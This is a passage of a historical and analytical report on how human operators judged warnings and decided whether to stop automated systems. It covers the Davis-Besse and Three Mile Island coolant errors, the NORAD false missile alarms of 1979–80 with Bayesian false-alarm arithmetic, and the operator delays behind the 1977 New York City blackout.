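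Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. His crew turned off the high-pressure injection for the same reason as the operators at Three Mile Island. They then realised that the relief valve was open, so they closed the block valve, after about 20 minutes by the Kemeny Commission's account and about 25 by the NRC's. Derivan recalls that even after they understood why the level was so high, that reading and their training made them reluctant to restart the injection.

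Davis-Besse escaped without serious consequences. The quicker diagnosis helped, but the plant had also been running at only 9% of full power, so its core produced far less decay heat. A B&W engineer later wrote in a memorandum that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come out of the water. The recovery shows that a crew could find the open valve in time, but it is weaker evidence that the same crew would have saved a reactor running at 97% of full power, as Three Mile Island was.

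### A warning that never reached the operators

Derivan watched the television reports from Three Mile Island in disbelief, wondering why the operators there had not known about the incident at Davis-Besse. Both B&W and the NRC had investigated it, but neither had sent other plants any information about how operators should respond.

The B&W memoranda that Derivan discusses show how one warning was lost. On 1 November 1977 a B&W employee named Kelly wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection when the level began to recover, without regard to the pressure. He suggested new guidelines to his superiors but asked only for their thoughts, and he did not explain that the level had risen because the water was boiling. The memo passed to a colleague named Walters, who replied nine days later that the operators had acted correctly in view of their training. Walters and the training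 department both assumed that the pressure and the level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, according to the Kemeny Commission, a senior B&W engineer urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions, but none came. An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and his work went to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. None of these warnings reached the control rooms.

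The commission called this a lack of "closure". People raised safety problems and even studied them, but nobody was responsible for getting solutions to the operators. The Tennessee engineer had worked out the essential problem more than a year before the accident, which suggests that it could have been understood at the time.

### Whose error?

The NRC's first inquiry mostly blamed the operators, at least as the press reported it. Time's *Human error is to blame*, a 1979 report on the four-month investigation, contrasted the NRC's findings with a film that Metropolitan Edison was showing to visitors. The film attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator mistakes. The utility had an interest in that version, but much of it has held up. *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reports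 that most investigators blamed equipment, training, design and procedures together. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies but had not considered most of them important. The NRC's own account now lists personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures.

The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it denied that this explained much. The operators were trained for normal operation, not for a serious accident. The procedures were confusing, and the one for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. The commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

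The commission also criticised the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks, in which cooling water escapes so quickly that operators have little time to act. Designers who had large breaks in mind had less reason to ask what an operator would need to know during a slow leak. Yet a 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could have the same consequences. The commission took this to mean that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the combined 400 or so years that its reactors had by then operated.

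Derivan thinks even this was too hard on the operators. He complains that the Kemeny Commission treated operator error as the fundamental cause, and that it never said plainly that B&W had misunderstood a leak at the top of the pressurizer. He is wrong about the first point, because the commission attributed that view to other investigations and disagreed with it. His second complaint is fairer, although the commission did write that the NRC, the utility and its suppliers all shared the operators' lack of understanding. Derivan has a personal interest in the question because he made the same decision himself in 1977.

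His best argument is the number of people involved. Five licensed operators at Davis-Besse accepted the decision to turn off the injection, and several more at Three Mile Island did the same. About a dozen trained people at two plants were all convinced that they were right. Carelessness could explain one or two of them, but their common training is a much better explanation for a dozen. If the utility had replaced the crew at Three Mile Island with another from the same course, it would probably have had the same accident.

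Derivan suspects that the investigators saw B&W's responsibility and avoided stating it, partly because the utility's owner was about to sue B&W. He offers no direct evidence. The case began in 1982, and the companies settled it the following year, before a court decided who was liable.

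## Telling a false alarm from a real one at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The crew at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading instrument and turned off a safeguard that was working. Less than eight months later, officers at NORAD and other US command posts saw displays showing a mass of Soviet missiles on their way. They halted the response within minutes because they checked the displays against other information. The same thing happened twice in June 1980. The officers had to stop a series of alert measures rather than switch off a machine, and each measure made US forces readier to fight a nuclear war.

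### Four command posts and one set of computers

NORAD's command post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, used a computer system called 427M. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million program instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It gathered data from satellites and radars around the world, worked out whether missiles were heading for North America, and sent the results to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists three main recipients: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. Canada's headquarters in Ottawa also received the messages.

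The satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. Since the two methods relied on different physical effects, whatever caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detected submarine-launched missiles. They depended on NORAD for all other radar data.

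A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America, so they had plenty of practice dismissing false indications.

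### A simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. These details come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on at the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The computers automatically sent the warning to the other command posts.

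NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president could command US forces in a nuclear war also took off, though without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) say that crews in the underground missile centres received a warning, which could have happened without any formal change in alert. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) also says that bomber crews went to their planes, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

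The length of the scare is uncertain too. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute, and that the conference rejected the attack as false in less than six. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave the NATO allies the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to say it was confident that no attack was under way. The conference may have reached its conclusion in less than six minutes, and NORAD may have made its formal statement at eight.

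Everyone agrees that simulated data reached a live system, but accounts differ on how. Many, including Wright's, say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was using attack-simulation software to test the 427M computers when the data somehow crossed into the regular display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received one for lack of funds.

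Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, since nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real twice more the following March. On 5 March the computer at a new radar station mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test. No forces reacted to either. The organisers of the satellite test had told all users about it 72 hours in advance and kept a telephone line open, so people recognised the mistake at once.

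### A chip that wrote twos

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so different posts received different numbers.

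On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the only response was a technical investigation. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The timeline below combines Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) with Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
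| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| Soon afterwards | A display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have already landed |
| About 26 minutes | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
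| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the commanders had concluded that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer at the Pentagon convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference was also a signal to get the airborne command post ready, and the aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that all was well. It stayed up for several hours. According to a Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated, the president's command aircraft also taxied into position, but an officer held it on the ground.

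The best-known story about these alarms comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, which the National Security Archive quotes. Gates writes that Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

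After 3 June, NORAD's engineers changed the computer program to detect and block the error. They also ran the system in the same configuration again to try to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. The new program did not immediately identify the error. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the alternate centre's 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD told the other posts straight away that it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended within about four minutes of the first false number, though SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon or evening, says the incident stayed below that level.

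This explanation is incomplete. Stray twos can turn 000 into 200 or 220, but they can't produce the 6, or the 9,000 missiles that appeared at the alternate centre on 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

### How they knew

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers concluded in June that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce. And the displays at the command posts showed different attacks.

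In November 1979, only the sensor data was much help in identifying the false alarm. The scenario was a realistic simulation, and Wright notes that it appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 missiles on the display. SAC and the Pentagon could check this themselves because some of the sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

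These alarms are better evidence than Three Mile Island for keeping a human in the loop, which means having a person approve an automatic system's actions, supervise it or be able to interrupt it. People at several posts checked their displays against separate evidence and against each other's displays, and nobody could launch a nuclear attack based on the display alone. After 3 June the command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so an officer could immediately report that a display was false.

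The officers still depended on machines to judge the alarms. The automatic sensors had been right throughout, and without them the officers would have had much less reason to doubt the display. They also did not stop every alert measure promptly. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The senators denied that the country had been anywhere near nuclear war, but GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Scott Sagan, in his study of nuclear-weapons safety, argued that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

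### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows why the separate evidence mattered so much. It compares how often an alarm comes from a real attack with how often it comes from a mistake. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates of the actual risk.

Suppose that the chance of an attack in any year is *a* = 1 in 1,000. The warning system detects a share *s* = 99% of attacks, and it produces *f* = 1 false alarm a year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

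$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{as}{as+f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

About 999 in 1,000 alarms would therefore be false, even though the system would detect nearly every attack. One false alarm a year is a reasonable assumption, since NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that faulty equipment might produce false information two or three times a year.

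Now add a second warning system that is just as sensitive, also gives one false alarm a year, and fails for unrelated reasons. The officers wait ten minutes to see whether it agrees. A year contains 52,560 periods of ten minutes, so the chance of a false alarm from the second system in that particular period is about 1 in 52,560. If it does agree, the calculation becomes:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99^2}{0.001 \times 0.99^2 + 1/52{,}560} \approx 0.98$$

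| What the officers see | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from the second system | 0.1% |
| One alarm, and the second system stays quiet | 0.001% |
| Two alarms from independent systems | 98% |
| Two alarms, if 1 false alarm in 100 affects both systems | 9% |

The last row shows that two systems that share even a small proportion of their false alarms are far less convincing together than two that share none. If the second "system" is only another screen connected to the same computer, it will almost always agree with the first, and the chance stays near 0.1%. For the same reason, the four command posts that displayed NORAD's simulated attack counted as one source.

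The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis that raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10, a single alarm would be real about one time in eleven. Wright thinks low tension between the superpowers helped officers doubt the alarm in November 1979, the month before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### Stopping too readily or too late

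People may have less than ten minutes to assess a warning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that on 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. The Pentagon had called Odom at four in the morning, and he wondered what to do with the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Exposing the mistake required another sensor, because the radar's own data would not have revealed it.

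Sensors can also detect a real launch without revealing its purpose. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and one seemed to be on a path that could lead to the United States. A second sensor would have confirmed that the missile was real, but not why it was fired.

Officers who wait for certainty may therefore wait too long. How much evidence they need depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If acting on a false alarm does harm *C*₁ and failing to act in a real attack does harm *C*₂, acting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂). Suppose that leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines because of a false alarm. The threshold is then about 0.01%, so a single alarm, which puts the chance of an attack at 0.1%,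 is enough to justify starting the engines. If a mistaken missile launch were 100 times as bad as a failure to launch in time, the threshold for launching would be 99%, and even two independent alarms in the example would fall just short.

SAC's rules partly followed this logic. SAC had kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground. Brown (1980) explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that crews therefore had to prepare to take off on any warning, however unlikely, to avoid being caught on the ground. The crews could shut the engines down again, and they often practised the procedure anyway.

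But even a reversible alert could alarm the other side. Brezhnev (1979) wrote in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* that the November signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a US defence official would not rule it out.

Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one, and Brown told Carter he wanted to make sure that did not happen. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a launch. Hart and Goldwater called finding the right balance "a continuing problem".

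A second source of evidence eases the trade-off, because it lets officers reject more false alarms without making the first sensor less sensitive. In the example, if the second system detects nothing, the estimated chance of an attack falls to 0.001%, which is too low to justify even starting the engines. SAC changed its rules so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Wright would go further and give up the option of launching land-based missiles before an attack lands, since submarines could still retaliate afterwards. Waiting would then be much less risky.

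### Separating tests and checking messages

NORAD built a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs to guard against failures like the one in November. GAO describes it as functionally equivalent to the system in the mountain, so programmers could develop and test software there without touching the live computers. It began limited operation in September 1980, ten months after the false alarm.

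The June alarms exposed a different weakness. The NORAD staff best placed to spot the errors could not see that they were sending out false warnings, because NORAD's own display received its data by another route. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown named three causes: the faulty circuit, poor error checking and the lack of any way to monitor outgoing messages. He thought that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the false alerts or cut them short.

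GAO reports changes that addressed every problem except the circuit itself. New programs traced each message through the system to check that the output matched the input. A new display showed the NORAD crew what the other posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. Line checks now used ordinary test messages instead of attack warnings filled with zeros, so a stray digit could no longer turn a check into a false warning of an attack.

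NORAD also adopted a stronger error check, the cyclic redundancy code. The sender's computer calculates a short number from the whole message and attaches it, and the receiver's computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something has changed along the way. The earlier checks were too simple to catch bursts of errors. The computers also removed and restored them as a message moved through the system, so a message corrupted between checks could be given a new, valid one. The new code could not have stopped the November alarm, because a simulated attack that enters at the start travels through the system intact.

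Brown warned that 552 circuit boards similar to the faulty one remained in the 427M system, and that engineers could not replace them quickly. GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, but expected that sensors could again produce false reports of launches, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

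## Deciding in time in the New York blackout of 1977

The officers at NORAD and the other command posts had only minutes to judge a warning, and they used them well. On the evening of 13 July 1977, the man running New York City's electricity grid had more than half an hour to act. Lightning had cut off much of the city's supply, and he needed to shed load by disconnecting some customers. He first tried to do this a few minutes before the grid failed, and he could not get the controls to work. More than eight million people lost power, some for 25 hours.

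Any stop that relies on a person has to pass a test of time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The available time ends when nobody can prevent the damage. A worker standing beside a sawmill belt can complete all four steps in a few seconds, but in New York they took 28 minutes, and by then the grid was already failing.

### A city that imported its power

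The utility Con Edison supplied New York City and most of Westchester County to the north. *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), a staff report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), reconstructs the evening from plant records, interviews and recordings of the operators' telephone calls. At 8:35 p.m. customers were using 6,091 MW. Con Edison's own plants produced 3,891 MW, and the other 2,200 MW came over ties, the lines to neighbouring utilities. Con Edison imported so much because its oil-burning plants in the city were expensive to run.

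Con Edison belonged to the New York Power Pool, through which the state's utilities coordinated their plants. A dispatcher at the pool's control centre near Albany could see what was happening across the state and tell Con Edison what to do, but only Con Edison's system operator had both the authority and the controls to disconnect customers in the city.

A transmission line can carry more than its normal load for a while, but it heats up, expands and sags. Engineers therefore give each line a normal rating and higher ratings for limited periods. At Con Edison, a line could carry a load at its highest rating for up to 20 minutes. If the load exceeded that rating, the company's procedures gave operators five minutes to bring it down.

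### Two lightning strikes

At 8:37 lightning hit a pair of lines in Westchester. Circuit breakers disconnected them, as they should, and normally at least one line would have been back in service within two seconds. But a loose nut stopped one breaker from closing again, and a badly timed signal disconnected a tie to the northwest. The Indian Point 3 nuclear reactor no longer had anywhere to send its power, so it shut down. Con Edison had lost 1,310 MW, but its other ties replaced nearly all of it at once, and the system was stable.

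Con Edison had the next 18 minutes to rebuild some margin. The pool's rules required it to keep some generators on automatic control, but it had none, so no plant raised its output in response to the loss. The operator asked for more power only after eight minutes. He expected 738 MW within ten minutes, but crews were inspecting some of the turbines he was counting on, and others had no staff. By FERC's figures, output had risen by about 550 MW when lightning struck again.

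The second strike, at 8:56, hit two more lines. One came back within seconds. The other stayed off because a device kept its breaker open to protect another Indian Point reactor from power surges, although that reactor was already out of service for repairs. Its loss cut the last tie to the northwest, which had been carrying 1,044 MW. A third line then tripped because a relay had a bent contact.

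Power surged onto the remaining ties. The main line from the north carried 1,356 MW, above its 20-minute rating of 1,016 MW. The tie to New Jersey carried 907 MW, above its rating of 717 MW. Under Con Edison's own rule, the operator had until 9:01 to reduce both flows.

### What the operator could do

FERC puts the shortfall at about 1,200 MW. The operator had several ways to reduce it, and they differed greatly in size and speed.

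| Measure | What it could contribute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shed load by remote control | About a quarter of demand, or nearly 1,500 MW | First attempt after 28 minutes |
| Raise output from Con Edison's plants | 585 MW over the next 23 minutes | The operator asked for maximum output after 10 minutes |
| Get more power from Long Island | About 400 MW | Long Island's utility raised output, but too late |
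| Lower the voltage by 5% | About 150 MW | Started after 18 minutes |

Lowering the voltage dims lights and reduces the power many appliances use, without disconnecting anyone. It was the mildest measure, but it covered only an eighth of the shortfall. The pool dispatcher could not ask Con Edison's neighbour on Long Island to shed load for Con Edison's benefit until Con Edison had cut its own load or voltage.

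The operator had to find only part of the 1,200 MW within five minutes. The northern line was 340 MW above its 20-minute rating and the New Jersey tie was 190 MW above, a total of 530 MW, or about 9% of demand. The required cut would have been somewhat larger, because cutting demand does not reduce the flow on each tie by exactly the amount needed. FERC says that shedding at least 500 MW of load was clearly necessary. Once the worst overloads were gone, the operator could have used the extra minutes to bring up more generators and reconnect people.

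Even without load shedding, the new generation nearly brought the flows back within limits. By 9:19 the New Jersey tie was within its normal rating, and the northern line was only 186 MW over its 20-minute limit. But the lines from the north had been overheating for 23 minutes, and one of them then failed. An operator watching the flows would have seen them improve while the lines got closer to failing.

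### A tie that carried nothing

The pool dispatcher told the operator to shed load within about a minute of the second strike. Two minutes later the dispatcher asked for about 400 MW and warned that Con Edison would otherwise lose everything. The operator said he was trying, and the dispatcher answered that the operator only had to hit the button and could worry about it afterwards. The dispatcher asked again at 9:02, and at 9:06 he complained to another utility that he had asked three times.

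The operator kept asking the pool to relieve the northern line instead. FERC thinks the two men understood the state of the grid differently. The operator apparently believed that the northwestern tie was still connected but carrying no power. The dispatcher knew it was disconnected and assumed the operator knew too. Neither man clearly said what he believed about the tie. The operator's requests would have made sense if the tie had been connected, since power might have come through it instead.

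The control room made this mistake easy. It displayed how much power each line was carrying but not whether the line was connected, so operators had to work that out from the flow. A reading of zero could mean that a line was disconnected or that it was connected but carrying no power. The dispatcher seems to have made the opposite mistake about the tie to Long Island. He told the operator that Con Edison had lost it as well, when it was still connected but carrying no power.

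As with the relief valve at Three Mile Island, the operator could have prevented the disaster without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. The five-minute rule depended only on how much power a line was carrying, which everyone could see, so the operator could have shed load first and looked for the missing tie afterwards.

### A call to a supervisor at home

At about 9:07 the operator telephoned his supervisor, the chief system operator, at home. Con Edison's procedures allowed this but did not require it. The supervisor had no displays, so the operator had to read out the state of the plants and lines. This worked at first, and in less than a minute the supervisor realised that there was a problem with the northwestern tie, something the operator had failed to work out in 12 minutes.

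The operator then suggested disconnecting the overloaded northern line. This would have relieved the line but pushed its load onto ties that could not carry it. The supervisor told him to lower the voltage instead. About four minutes later, the supervisor had to repeat the instruction before the operator began, and the reduction took another five minutes.

Meanwhile, the supervisor asked about one of the northern lines, which was out of service, and the operator answered with a figure for the other. From then on the supervisor had the two lines mixed up. The call also kept the operator from talking to anyone else, so the pool dispatcher, who had most of the information the supervisor lacked, could not reach him. The pool dispatcher passed his requests to another Con Edison dispatcher, who said yes each time, but no load was shed. According to FERC, the pool's hot line would very probably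 have got through, but nobody used it.

At 9:19 a line further north, which fed the overloaded one, short-circuited, probably because it had sagged into a tree. Forty seconds later a transformer tripped under the extra load. The supervisor ordered load shedding at 9:20.

| Step | Time | Minutes after the second strike |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports losing a line | 8:56 | Less than 1 |
| *Five-minute limit passes* | 9:01 | 5 |
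| The supervisor identifies the missing tie | 9:08 | 12 |
| *A line from the north fails* | 9:19 | 23 |
| The supervisor orders load shedding | 9:20 | 24 |
| The operator first tries to shed load | 9:24 | 28 |
| *The last ties are gone* | 9:30 | 34 |

The operator noticed the trouble almost immediately, but he took about 11 minutes to diagnose it and another 12 to decide what to do. Even if he had diagnosed it instantly, the 12 minutes he took to decide would have put him well past the limit.

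FERC concluded that nobody should pass a decision to someone else while lines are above their short-time ratings, and that whoever is on duty must be able to make it. That seems right. The supervisor did diagnose the fault during the call and stop the operator from making a serious mistake, but he would have been far more useful in the same room.

### What a needless cut would have cost

The operator may have hesitated because shedding load does certain harm to prevent harm that is only possible. A rough calculation shows how far the balance was in favour of acting. Suppose that he had disconnected 530 MW for an hour. Customers would have gone without 530 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Suppose also that a complete blackout would cut off 6,000 MW for an average of 15 hours, or 90,000 MWh. By the rule for acting on uncertain warnings that the NORAD example used, shedding load is worthwhile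 if the chance of a blackout is above:

$$\frac{530}{530 + 90{,}000} \approx 0.6\%$$

An operator who followed this rule could disconnect people needlessly more than a hundred times for every blackout he prevented and still do more good than harm. The figures are assumptions, and losing a megawatt-hour does not do the same harm everywhere. But a citywide blackout probably does more harm per megawatt-hour lost than a short local one. *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout* (Corwin and Miles, 1978) estimated the cost at more than $350 million and described this as a lower bound. Looting and arson accounted for almost half of it.

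This calculation counts harm the same whoever causes it. An operator may not, because he would have to answer for a blackout he ordered but could blame lightning for one he failed to prevent. We can only guess whether such thoughts held this operator back. A written limit helps in either case, because an operator who sheds load after five minutes is then following orders.

### The wrong position of a switch

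The supervisor told the operator to shed load on the 4-kilovolt network, and the operator asked where he could cut it out. FERC takes this as a sign of how confused he was, since the procedure was fairly routine and the manual set it out clearly. A few minutes later, the operator told the supervisor that the buttons would not trip the breakers.

The control panel had a master switch with one position for shedding load and another for frequency control. To shed load, the operator had to set this switch and then press an "area trip" button for each station. FERC infers from his remarks that he turned the switch the wrong way, in which case the buttons would have had no effect. His recorded remarks are consistent with a simple slip but do not prove it.

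The panel let operators choose exactly which areas to disconnect. This was useful for local problems but much less suitable for an operator who needed to disconnect several hundred megawatts at once. FERC recommended adding a simple control for large blocks of load, worked by two buttons. A single button would have been quicker, but easier to press by accident.

At 9:22 the Long Island operator protected his own system by disconnecting its tie to Con Edison, which was carrying 520 MW. The pool had agreed to this, and neither he nor the pool had been able to reach Con Edison's operator. FERC considers the decision prudent, because Long Island could well have collapsed too. But the disconnection shifted nearly all of the 520 MW onto Con Edison's two remaining ties. Both were far over their limits, and at 9:29:41 equipment on the New Jersey tie failed. The last tie tripped at once, leaving New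 York disconnected from neighboring systems.

### Two seconds for the automatic system

Generators on a grid turn in step, and in the United States they keep the current alternating at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers use more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Con Edison had relays that automatically disconnected blocks of customers when the frequency fell to 59.3, 58.8, 58.3 and 57.8 Hz.

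When New York separated from its neighbours, demand was 5,981 MW and the city's plants were producing 4,282 MW, a shortfall of 1,699 MW, or 28% of demand. The frequency dropped to around 57.4 to 57.9 Hz in about two seconds. The operator had had 34 minutes to shed load before the separation, but nobody could have done it in two seconds.

The relays were fast enough. Within ten seconds they disconnected between 1,440 and 2,200 MW of load, which left the city only about 260 MW short on the lower estimate and with more power than it needed on the higher one. Then a large generator, Ravenswood 3, tripped while producing 844 MW.

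| | If relays shed 1,440 MW | If relays shed 2,200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining demand | 4,541 MW | 3,781 MW |
| Balance with 4,282 MW of generation | 259 MW short | 501 MW to spare |
| Balance after Ravenswood 3 tripped | 1,103 MW short | 343 MW short |

The load shedding had caused the loss of Ravenswood 3. Long underground cables tend to raise a grid's voltage, while customers' motors and other equipment tend to lower it. When the relays disconnected so many customers at once, the voltage rose by as much as 11.5% in some places. Automatic regulators responded by weakening the generators' magnetic fields. At Ravenswood 3 the effect resembled a complete loss of the field, so a protective relay tripped the generator.

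All the automatic load shedding had now operated. The operator's remote controls covered part of the same load, so the operator probably had little left to disconnect. The frequency had fallen to about 57.8 Hz, which slowed the pumps and fans inside the power stations. This reduced the stations' output and lowered the frequency further. After about three and a half minutes another large generator tripped, and by 9:36 the whole system was down.

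The automatic load shedding failed as a safeguard because it did not save the system. FERC says that it worked correctly, which is true of the relays, and that the frequency would apparently have recovered if the voltage had not caused trouble. A full-scale test would have been impractical and a good simulation very difficult, but even a limited simulation should have given some warning. Shedding less load half an hour earlier would have been much safer, because the neighbouring utilities could still have helped keep the frequency and voltage steady.

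### A slow restart and a quick stop

A blackout protects most of a grid's equipment, and Con Edison's generators stopped without damage. But the grid was hard to restart. Its high-voltage cables relied on oil under pressure for insulation, and the oil pumps ran on power from the grid. Con Edison had expected the pressure to last four hours, but reports of low pressure came in by 11:16 p.m., less than two hours after the collapse. Several cable connections burst when operators tried to energise them. Turbines that should have started without outside power also failed to do so. An early attempt to restore large areas at once damaged more equipment, and the last customers got their power back at about 11:20 the following night.

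The city's subway staff had much less warning than Con Edison, but they stopped the trains in time. Between 9:20 and 9:30 the transit authority's instruments showed the power failing, and drivers reported flashing or dark signals. The command centre radioed the drivers of all 213 trains to go to the nearest station and stay there. Only seven trains, with fewer than 1,000 passengers, got stuck between stations. Everyone was out by 12:10 a.m., with no reported injuries.

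Stopping a train at a station is an easier decision than blacking out part of a city, because it does little harm and staff can reverse it within minutes if the alarm is false. The command centre also chose the right safe state, because ordering the trains to stop immediately would have left many passengers in dark tunnels.

### Who was to blame

In its interim report that summer, Con Edison said that some equipment had not performed as expected after the lightning, according to *Con Ed tells how it happened*, a summary of a trade magazine article. The company thought its automatic load shedding should have prevented the blackout, and it withheld blame until it had analysed all the data. By December it had admitted that it was wrong to rely on automatic load shedding as a last line of defence. It also accepted that some of its operating practices were deficient, but mostly defended its planning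 and design.

FERC called the operator's failure to act the single most important cause of the blackout. It also blamed management for complacency and poor preparation. The operator had plenty of experience, and his training had covered the controls, but nobody had made sure that he could perform under stress. FERC considered the control room old-fashioned but adequate.

The city's commission of inquiry put more of the blame on the company. It called the control centre obsolescent, said Con Edison had been importing too much power, and suggested that it had neglected reliability for profit. It wanted public officials to appoint some of the company's directors. The state's investigation stressed weaknesses in the transmission system's design and the lack of a unified command, and recommended that the state eventually take over the system.

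These accounts agree on most of the technical facts and agree that timely action could have prevented a complete shutdown. They disagree mainly about why the operator did not act in time. FERC had a stake in the dispute, because the city also blamed its predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, for not enforcing recommendations the commission had made after a large blackout in 1965. FERC's assessment is probably too generous to the control room's equipment. Operators had to guess whether a line was connected, and a single switch in the wrong position could disable load shedding. The operator did make mistakes, but the equipment made at least two of them easier to make.

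### The storm of 26 September

Less than three months later, another storm hit the same system. Over about 73 minutes, Con Edison lost eight transmission lines and four large generating units. FERC considers this a more severe loss than the one in July, but nearly everyone kept power.

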